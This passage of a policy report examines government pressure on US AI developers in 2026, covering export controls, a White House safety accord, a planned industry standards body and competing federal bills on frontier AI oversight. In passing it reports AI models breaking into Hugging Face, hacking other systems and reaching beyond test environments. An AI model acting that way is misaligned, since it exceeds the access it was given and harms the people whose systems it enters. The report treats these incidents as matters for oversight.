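Lin cited *Vullo* to argue that the government cannot avoid the First Amendment by attacking a speaker's business relationships instead of its words. Hegseth's boycott closely resembles that kind of attack, since it used other companies' fear of losing military contracts to isolate Anthropic.

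*Vullo* would be much less useful against the pressure on OpenAI. The case protects speech, and it is unclear whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. The company would also have to sue officials whose goodwill it wanted for its next release. Customers who objected to the delay would struggle too. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also in 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that social media users who blamed official pressure for the removal of their posts could not sue, because they could not trace the removals to the officials. Even the NRA gained little beyond the principle, because an appeals court decided in 2025 that Vullo was immune from paying damages.

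Retaliation is also harder to prove when officials apply pressure in private. Anthropic could show it largely because Trump and Hegseth announced their reasons to millions of people.

In June officials held back two companies' releases, but in September the president threatened companies that slowed AI development. A developer could therefore get into trouble for releasing a model too early or for building one too slowly, and no statute defined the limits. *Vullo* might help a company that officials punished for *saying* AI was dangerous, but a decision to train models more slowly is probably conduct, and so less protected.

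The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, took a more conventional approach. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the commission had confirmed issuing subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A subpoena is compulsory, but it has a legal basis and a company can ask a judge to limit it. The commission also had real incidents to investigate, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The investigation is not obviously retaliation, since it covers a company that had cooperated with the administration as well as one that had sued it. But an agency can use a justified investigation as leverage, and outsiders would find that hard to detect.

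### The four accountability questions

| Question | The Pentagon's label | The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 controls | The GPT-5.6 delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who authorised it?** | Hegseth, under two statutes. One court found that he had misused the first, and another upheld his use of the second. | The Commerce Department, under export-control powers | OpenAI, after government pressure |
| **Who learns what?** | The public saw the announcements at once and much of the internal record through the lawsuits. | Anthropic heard some evidence orally. The public learned the conditions for lifting the controls, but not the government's full reasons for imposing them. | The public knows that OpenAI made changes, but not which ones. |
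| **Who may question it?** | Two courts and Congress | Congress, and courts to a limited extent | Congress and the press |
| **Who can impose consequences?** | Courts can cancel the label, and Congress can change the law. | Congress can restrict the power. The department can reimpose the controls on Anthropic. | Congress can legislate, but a court has no order to cancel. |

The first column, which covers the government's most aggressive behavior, has the best answers. Anthropic could challenge the government's formal designations, and a judge could make officials produce their memo.

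### How much did courts, press and Congress achieve?

The courts produced the fullest account of either dispute. Lin blocked the ban four weeks after the president's post and gave final judgment after six months. The D.C. Circuit took more than six months to decide that the other designation was lawful. Lin's injunction came early enough to matter commercially. Over a hundred business customers had already contacted Anthropic about the ban, and one partner had replaced Claude on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. But Lin could only cancel what officials had done, and her judgment did not fine anyone or restore the Pentagon's trust in the company.

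No court ruled on the model controls during the 18 days they lasted. Negotiation was faster than litigation and probably the rational choice for a company losing customers every day. It also meant officials never had to defend their evidence before a judge.

Journalists often informed the public sooner than the courts did. They reported both sides' positions on military AI in January and February, before the ultimatum, and Reuters obtained the letter containing Lutnick's conditions almost as soon as he set them. Without that letter, the public would have known that the controls had ended but not what Anthropic had promised in return. Reporters had less success with GPT-5.6, where they depended on what Altman chose to tell them.

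Outside groups also supported Anthropic in court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for the company from 149 former judges, retired military officers, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. One outside brief supported the government. The OpenAI and Google employees backed Anthropic even though their companies stood to gain its business.

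Congress had the most power in these disputes but made the least use of it. Hegseth notified its committees of the designation, as the law required, but did not say in his letters which milder measures he had considered. The committees could have asked him. Congress could also decide whether "manipulate" requires a bad motive, whether the armed forces may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and what reasons the Commerce Department must give before it switches off a model. Instead, it left those questions to three appeals judges, a contract negotiation and a letter sent late on a Friday afternoon.

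## Can AI companies police themselves with government approval?

After a summer of bans, export controls and an unofficial delay, President Trump asked the leading AI companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI). Three of the six were already planning a private body to write common standards, modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Unlike the stockbrokers' regulator, it would have no public agency overseeing it.

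### Four layers of control

The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, was not among them. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks or might break into other systems by itself
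2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether anyone has fixed the problems they reveal
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all this and receives the reports

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements but leaves open the possibility of later laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. The libertarian Cato Institute was fairly pleased. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions unanswered.

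The design resembles the way large companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. In accounting, though, the law backs each layer, and a board inspects the auditors. AI auditing has no such board. Congress created the accounting board after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, followed by its auditor, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

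The auditors report to the company's own directors, which makes the directors the forum in Bovens's sense. Independent directors can be demanding, but Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who demand too much.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of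 staff. It is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as companies, but no reported member comes from any of these or from Congress.

The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and to determine the federal government's responsibility, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). The report is therefore due around February 2027. Another aim is to prevent "overregulation", according to the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The members may disagree about what counts as overregulation, since *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Force has to reconcile "fiercely divided" factions in the Cabinet.

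The Force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). According to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026), the Force has focused on using existing law to make companies behave responsibly.

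Existing law gives individual members of the Force considerable power over the companies. Ferguson's commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and Michael led the negotiations that ended with the Pentagon excluding Anthropic. A company might therefore be reluctant to refuse a request from the Force, which makes the voluntary system look rather like informal pressure.

### A standards authority without a government

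OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July had called for an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful models before release (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). The body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

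The companies first wanted federal oversight. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李, reports that a draft executive order for a joint public–private regulator stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new AI rules, and that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The planned body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, decide how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Certification could partly fill the gap in the accord, since the body would at least vet the auditors.

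The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself or leave that to CAISI, which some members thought had too few resources. Candidates for its leadership included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and technology advisers to both Biden and Trump. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, were possible scientific advisers. Nobody had yet approached some of these people. In mid-October Austin said the companies were still building the organisation.

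The body's scope is its most contentious feature. Meta and many open-source developers would probably be outside the first round of evaluations, but the body would write the benchmarks that decide which models it covers, so it could bring them in later. Some people in the industry told The Information that they feared a new barrier to entry, 李 reports. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group, doubted that a new organisation would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes create such groups mainly to answer public concern.

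### How the SEC supervises a private regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Its predecessor registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, in 1939. A firm that sells securities to the public generally has to join. FINRA's rules therefore have the force of law behind them, and the statute gives the SEC control over those rules:

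1. FINRA files a proposed rule with the SEC and explains its purpose.
2. The SEC publishes the proposal and invites anyone to comment.
3. The SEC normally has 45 days from publication, or 90 if it extends the deadline, to approve the rule, reject it or open proceedings to examine it further. Proceedings can extend the total to 240 days.
4. The SEC may approve the rule only if it is consistent with the securities statute. If the SEC misses its deadline, the rule counts as approved.
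5. The SEC can later add to, change or delete FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

(A few kinds of rule, such as changes to fees, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC can suspend them.)

Penalties go through a similar process. If FINRA's staff accuse a broker of cheating customers, a hearing panel decides the case, and the broker can appeal to a FINRA council whose members are mostly from outside the industry. The broker can then ask the SEC for a fresh review of the case. The SEC can uphold, reduce or cancel the penalty, and the broker can challenge its decision in a federal appeals court. The SEC can also inspect FINRA, remove its directors and revoke its registration.

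This supervision can still fail. Bernard Madoff ran an enormous fraud from a firm that belonged to FINRA, and the SEC missed it too, despite repeated complaints. But because the SEC is a public agency, its inspector general investigated the failure and Congress questioned its officials in public.

### What courts require

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the producers of most of the country's coal and representatives of most miners set maximum hours for the entire industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the people setting the rules could have interests opposed to those of the competitors they bound. Four years later, the Court upheld a revised law under which coal producers proposed prices and a federal commission approved or rejected them. Private bodies may therefore help to regulate, but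 a public authority has to make the final decision.

The appeals court in Washington applied that principle to FINRA in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024). FINRA wanted to expel Alpine, a brokerage, through an expedited process. Expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it, and the firm could have collapsed in the meantime. The court held that Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that this gave a private body too much unsupervised power. It barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC could review the case, but let the rest of the proceeding continue. The ruling was preliminary, so it did not settle whether FINRA's other powers are constitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025.

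These cases would not forbid the AI standards authority, because a body that companies join voluntarily exercises no government power. A legal problem would arise if Congress required every developer to obey it. A law under which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided which rival models needed testing would look much like the coal law of 1935. The case is less clear if officials made the body's certificate a condition of a defence contract or of lifting an export control. Its rules would then bind companies in practice, though no legislature had voted to give it that power.

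| Feature | FINRA | The planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | Statute and registration with the SEC | Agreement among companies |
| **Members** | Most firms that sell securities to the public | Undecided; three founders |
| **Approval of rules** | The SEC, after public comment | No public agency |
| **Penalties** | Fines, suspension and expulsion from the business | Not announced |
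| **Appeals** | The SEC, then a federal court | None announced |

Austin argues that FINRA works only because the SEC oversees it, and that the AI body is unlikely to get an equivalent overseer. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that nobody has set out the AI body's enforcement powers. Clayton would understand what is missing because he used to chair the SEC (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*).

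### Earlier promises to the White House

AI companies have made such promises before. In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including outside testing, protection of unreleased model weights and public reports on what models could do. Apple joined in 2024. All six signatories of the 2026 accord except xAI had made these earlier commitments.

Jennifer Wang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), used a detailed rubric based on the commitments to score the sixteen companies on public evidence that they had met them. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

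The method counts only what companies disclose. A company with excellent security would score zero if it kept its measures private, and there are good reasons to do so, since the details could help attackers. The low scores therefore do not prove that companies broke their promises, but they do show that the public could not tell whether many of them had kept them. This is a serious weakness in a system that relies on public embarrassment rather than fines to hold companies to their promises.

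Later assessments used different criteria but reached similar results. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, graded eight developers on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and be open about their testing. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking that promise in 2025, when it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before the model's safety document.

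Some evidence already counts against the accord's internal layers. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other systems. An internal team can find a problem without being able to make anyone fix it. The accord makes a board committee responsible for the fix, which is an improvement if the committee hears about the warning in time.

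### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new software called MCAS pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing employees, who checked designs on the agency's behalf.

After an 18-month investigation, the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that some of these employees had failed to pass important information to the FAA. In a 2012 simulator session, for example, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed pilots would react in about four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA. In 2013, Boeing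 staff discussed presenting MCAS as part of an older system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. An employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed.

In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. The FAA's formal power to refuse approval did little good when the agency lacked the information or the will to use that power.

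Defenders of delegation can fairly reply that the FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees for decades, that American flying became very safe during that time, and that the agency could never hire enough engineers to do everything itself. Congress responded in December 2020 by tightening delegation without ending it. The AI accord also improves on Boeing's arrangement by calling for auditors from outside the company. But those auditors could not withdraw a model, whereas the FAA could ground the 737 MAX and eventually did.

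### Speed, shared incidents and peer pressure

Self-regulation has advantages for a technology that changes every few months. Developers know their models best, and an industry body could revise a test within weeks of discovering a new danger, while the SEC can take 240 days over a single rule. Companies may also report embarrassing incidents more readily to colleagues than to an agency that could fine them. Mascellino reports that, before the accord existed, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases of their models reaching beyond a test environment. Sharing the details of such incidents could help competitors prevent similar ones.

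The American nuclear industry offers some evidence that companies can police themselves when a public regulator backs them up. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, because another accident anywhere could have ruined them all. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how the institute repeatedly criticised Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute then pressed the owner's directors, and senior executives left. The institute had known about the problems long before the scandal, but the company didn't listen until the regulator acted.

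Supporters of the accord can answer that its promises have some force. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives consumers, and it has often treated broken privacy promises as deception. It might treat a false claim about an independent safety audit the same way. Customers and insurers could also insist on certification. But the commission would be deciding whether to sue while its chairman sat on the task force that manages the government's relations with the same companies.

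An expert body can also be part of government rather than industry. In October 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute announced plans to develop best practice with AI companies without trying to mandate it (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). This arrangement has no more legal force than the American one, but a minister is accountable for the people writing the standards.

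### Rivals and antitrust law

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said everyone agreed on the need for guardrails and the dispute was over "who writes them", The Straits Times reports. Cohere competes with these developers, so it has an interest in making this accusation. But standards bodies do sometimes serve their members at competitors' expense. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held a respected engineering society liable under antitrust law, which prohibits companies from conspiring to restrict competition. Officials of the society had used its name to suggest that a small company's boiler safety device was dangerous, and one of them worked for that company's main competitor.

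The founders could reply that small developers benefit from being left out, since testing is expensive and their models are less dangerous. This is a good reason not to test their models, but it does little to justify excluding the developers from writing rules that might apply to them within a year.

The founders also worry about antitrust law. Courts generally tolerate joint safety tests, but an agreement among competitors to develop AI more slowly would be much riskier legally. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its members could refuse to compete on price because cheap designs might be unsafe. FINRA faces less antitrust risk because the SEC's supervision displaces much of antitrust law for brokers.

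Austin thinks the accord works as a soft antitrust waiver, because the president has approved regular meetings among competitors. She adds that it could just as easily work as a threat, since officials can tolerate the coordination they like and prosecute the rest. They might then accept a joint incident database but not a joint pause, without any change in the law. The president's approval also does not bind state attorneys general, private plaintiffs or the next administration. In 1947, Forrestal similarly warned the telegraph companies that he could not bind his successors.

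Companies can already ask the Justice Department to review a proposed arrangement and say whether it intends to sue, and the department publishes its answer. This process leaves room for some discretion, which a defender of the accord could call unavoidable because nobody knows in advance which kinds of cooperation AI safety will need. In 2004, Congress also reduced the damages that standards bodies face if they are open, balance competing interests and allow appeals. That law doesn't protect the companies that take part, so an agreement to slow development would still need a new statute.

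## Which rules would keep a partnership accountable?

The White House accord has no legal force, so the only American statutes written specifically for frontier AI are state laws. Several bills in Congress would go further, but they differ mainly on who would have the power to stop a dangerous model and who would check that decision.

### What state law already requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the governor's emergency services office. The deadline for reporting is 15 days, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Companies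 must also confidentially share internal risk assessments with the state, a duty described in The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* before the legislature passed the bill. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar, but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations.

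Neither law lets officials delay or block a model's release. Both require companies to explain their conduct to a state government, but neither requires federal agencies to explain theirs. A legal duty to publish is still more secure than a promise, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because companies might otherwise disclose less as their models become more powerful.

### Two drafts of a federal law

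Six House members, three from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In October Politico published a competing draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic's draft would apply to risks of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The FRONTIER Act has the same thresholds, but the two drafts differ on who decides.

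The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary block a model by order. Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court first, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

| Question | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Who may block a model?** | The commerce secretary | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
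| **On what showing?** | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days, then a written finding for each further 90 | A detailed case for an imminent risk, which the court judges without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It must also weigh the harm that blocking would do. |
| **Who licenses evaluators?** | A new under secretary of commerce, who can revoke the licence | Nobody. Evaluators register with the department and certify themselves. |
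| **Which state laws would it override?** | Laws on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports | Much the same laws, plus state orders suspending a model because of catastrophic risk |

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors aimed the last provision at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). One sponsor, Scott Peters, wanted uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte reported. Campaign groups including Common Cause and Consumer Reports want states to be able to add to federal rules, and ARI (2026) and its co-signatories asked the Senate for this in a September letter.

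Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Hashim, expects self-certified auditors to compete to be the cheapest and "least bothersome". Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode pointed out that the court would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not from failing to block it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, that the power to halt a model is substantial and that Congress should guard it against abuse. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so, but it had also lost two models for 18 days without seeing the evidence. The company promised to revise how the draft treats state laws.

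Anthropic's concern about abuse applies to the FRONTIER Act too. A company could not challenge the secretary's first, provisional order in court. It would have to apply for a hearing inside the Commerce Department, wait up to 30 days for the result, and then up to another week for a final order it could challenge. A repeat of the June controls could therefore begin and end before a judge considered the evidence. The secretary would have to send a provisional order to Congress within three days, but would have to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order.

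The FRONTIER Act is stricter with the government in another respect. It would be the only legal way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could use export controls against a model only by giving another reason. Anthropic's draft would leave export controls as they are.

### Bills since the election

In September, senators from both parties were discussing a duty of care that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Deccan Chronicle, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

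After the November elections, legislators proposed stronger bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) describes three: a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None would override stronger state laws, which means Trahan has dropped the most disputed part of the July text.

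The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed. Any bill that passes will need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Meanwhile, the White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### Authority with an expiry date

A partnership that rests on an agreement or a minister's decision can change without a vote. A House draft of June 2026 would have written CAISI into law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A statute makes clear that the legislature authorised the partnership, and an expiry date requires legislators to decide whether to renew it.

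The same June draft would have overridden state laws for only three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)), but the July text removed the time limit. Three years is already a long time in AI, and without a limit, weak federal rules could block stronger state ones indefinitely.

A testing agency with an expiry date may lose staff as that date approaches, and legislators can attach its renewal to a must-pass bill, as some plan to do with Section 702. Congress could reduce both problems by making the agency and its reporting duties permanent and letting only its powers to restrict models expire.

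### Publication, reasons and deadlines

The government could publish its agreements with developers, a list of the models it has tested and a short summary of each result, so that outsiders know what to ask for. Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes some results. If testing is voluntary, though, companies might respond by providing fewer models, so a duty to publish works best alongside a legal right of access to models.

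The July FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to publish their evaluators' reports within 30 days. Developers could redact trade secrets and security details if they described and justified each redaction. But only federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask for a review of the redactions, and the government's copies of the full reports would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. Even a small change, such as letting journalists ask an independent inspector to review a redaction, would have a considerable effect.

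Written reasons would have helped in June, when Anthropic received a directive without specific evidence and OpenAI changed a model in ways that neither side explained. American merger law already combines notice with a deadline. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information, but they have to go to court to stop the deal if the companies do not give in.

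The rules have to specify whether a company may release its model if officials miss the review deadline. Allowing release could let a dangerous model through when the agency is understaffed, while forbidding it lets officials block a model by doing nothing. Allowing release seems better when the agency also has an emergency power to stop it, because officials then have to block a model openly.

### A judge within days

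A review that comes after a launch window has closed is of little use to a company, so a company that expects such a delay will probably settle. Two American workplace safety laws handle urgency differently. A federal inspector who finds an imminent danger in a factory cannot close the factory, so the Labor Department has to ask a court for an order. A mine inspector can order workers out at once, and the owner can challenge the order afterwards.

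Anthropic's draft resembles the factory rule, and Cimino cited workplace safety to defend the draft. Mowshowitz thinks officials should block a model first and argue later, because some AI mistakes could be impossible to undo. His argument is most convincing for models whose weights a company plans to publish, since nobody can take the weights back once they are public. A company can switch off a closed model after release, though not before it has done some damage.

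A reasonable compromise would let the regulator act first but guarantee a court hearing within a week. A lawyer with a security clearance could challenge secret evidence on the company's behalf, much as outside lawyers can now argue before the surveillance court. Even then, few judges could assess a cyber evaluation without their own expert.

### Committees that can read the evidence

Congress needs technical expertise to know what explanations to demand. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science. A new committee or office could employ engineers with security clearances and the right to see test results, contracts and orders. The FRONTIER Act would give four committees the orders and the reasons for them, but no technical staff.

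The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had the information but became an advocate for the programme. Rotating the members could help, though the committee would lose some expertise. The Senate Intelligence Committee once limited its members to eight years, partly to stop them from growing too close to the agencies, but dropped the limit in 2004 to give them time to learn the subject. Longer terms for staff and shorter ones for legislators might keep some of the expertise and some of the independence.

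### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Inspectors are useful because even an organization that reports honestly chooses what to report. Amodei has written of Anthropic's reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An inspector with a right of entry could make that choice instead, at both companies and agencies.

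American inspectors general already have broad access to their agencies' files, but the president can remove them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A judge later ruled that eight of the dismissals were unlawful, but did not reinstate anyone. An AI inspector would need a fixed term, and perhaps should be appointed and dismissed by a legislature rather than a president. Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits government spending, is an officer of the House of Commons and can be removed only if both houses of Parliament vote for it.

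Whistleblowers can reveal problems that inspectors do not know to look for. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks. Developers may not punish them for warning managers, the attorney general or federal authorities about a catastrophic danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous channel for raising concerns. But an engineer on another team who saw a falsified test result might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act adds no whistleblower protection.

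Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from May 2025, would cover employees and contractors across the industry. Anyone whose employer retaliated could complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department did not decide within 180 days. Congress has not passed the bill. The June draft of the main House bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, included whistleblower protections, but the July FRONTIER Act did not. The July text would let anyone report an incident to the regulator in confidence, but would not stop a company from firing an employee who did.

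Whistleblowers can be mistaken or have a grudge. Those with security clearances also risk prosecution if they go to the press, so they need officials who can lawfully hear classified information, such as an inspector or a committee's cleared staff.

### Regulators and evaluators

The atomic energy programme showed why an agency that promotes an industry should not also regulate it. All three bills discussed in December would nonetheless place the regulator in the Commerce Department, which promotes exports of American AI. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary in charge and make the final decision on blocking a model. An independent commission would separate promotion from regulation, but it would take longer to set up and might have trouble recruiting engineers. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier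 AI* describes an alternative from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make testing compulsory and assign it to the Energy Department, which is itself a major user of AI.

If there are several developers, someone can still refuse the government, and the government has an alternative if one company's model is unsafe. But having more developers also increases the pressure to race. Adding evaluators carries less risk, provided that developers cannot choose the most lenient one.

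Evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring and paying their own auditors. In the study, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report illegal pollution as legal, and the factories they audited reduced their emissions. A regulator could likewise assign evaluators to AI developers and pay them from a levy on the developers, though rechecking would be harder because testing an AI model requires more judgement than measuring smoke. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and pay their own licensed evaluators, and the Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether the evaluators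 were independent.

### Limits on what the state may do

Most of these safeguards concern the release of models, so they would not have settled the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over how the government uses models. The FRONTIER Act does not address government use, since its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government".

Congress has set public limits on military power before. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally prevents federal troops from enforcing domestic law unless Congress has authorised it. A similar statute could say when the armed forces may use AI to watch Americans and which decisions to use force must involve a human. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but a defence secretary can rewrite it. On surveillance, the House passed a bill in April 2024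 to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it.

Adversaries can learn from public limits what American forces will not do. The limits are also hard to enforce in secret programmes, so inspectors would need access to records of how agencies use the models. Even so, public limits would outlast any one company's contract.

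### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lottery, who hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. It can give the public a say on matters that elections rarely settle, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster progress. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country change its constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament called a referendum, and voters repealed the ban the following year.

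There is less evidence about citizen panels on AI. An eleven-member People's Panel held during Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 recommended giving citizens a continuing role in AI policy, but the government had not commissioned the panel and had no duty to respond. In 2024 Belgium convened 60 randomly selected residents over three weekends to discuss the EU's approach to AI. They finished after the European Parliament had voted on the AI Act. Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots included more than 1,500 people in four countries, but the company chose the subject and decided what to do with the results.

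These exercises suggest that ordinary people are willing to discuss AI seriously, but they provide almost no evidence that an assembly can change a government's AI policy. A legislature could make such a change more likely by commissioning an assembly before drafting a bill and promising to vote on the assembly's recommendations. The organisers would still influence the outcome through their choice of experts. An assembly also takes months, so it is unsuitable for deciding whether to release a particular model.

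### A cyber risk found ten days before release

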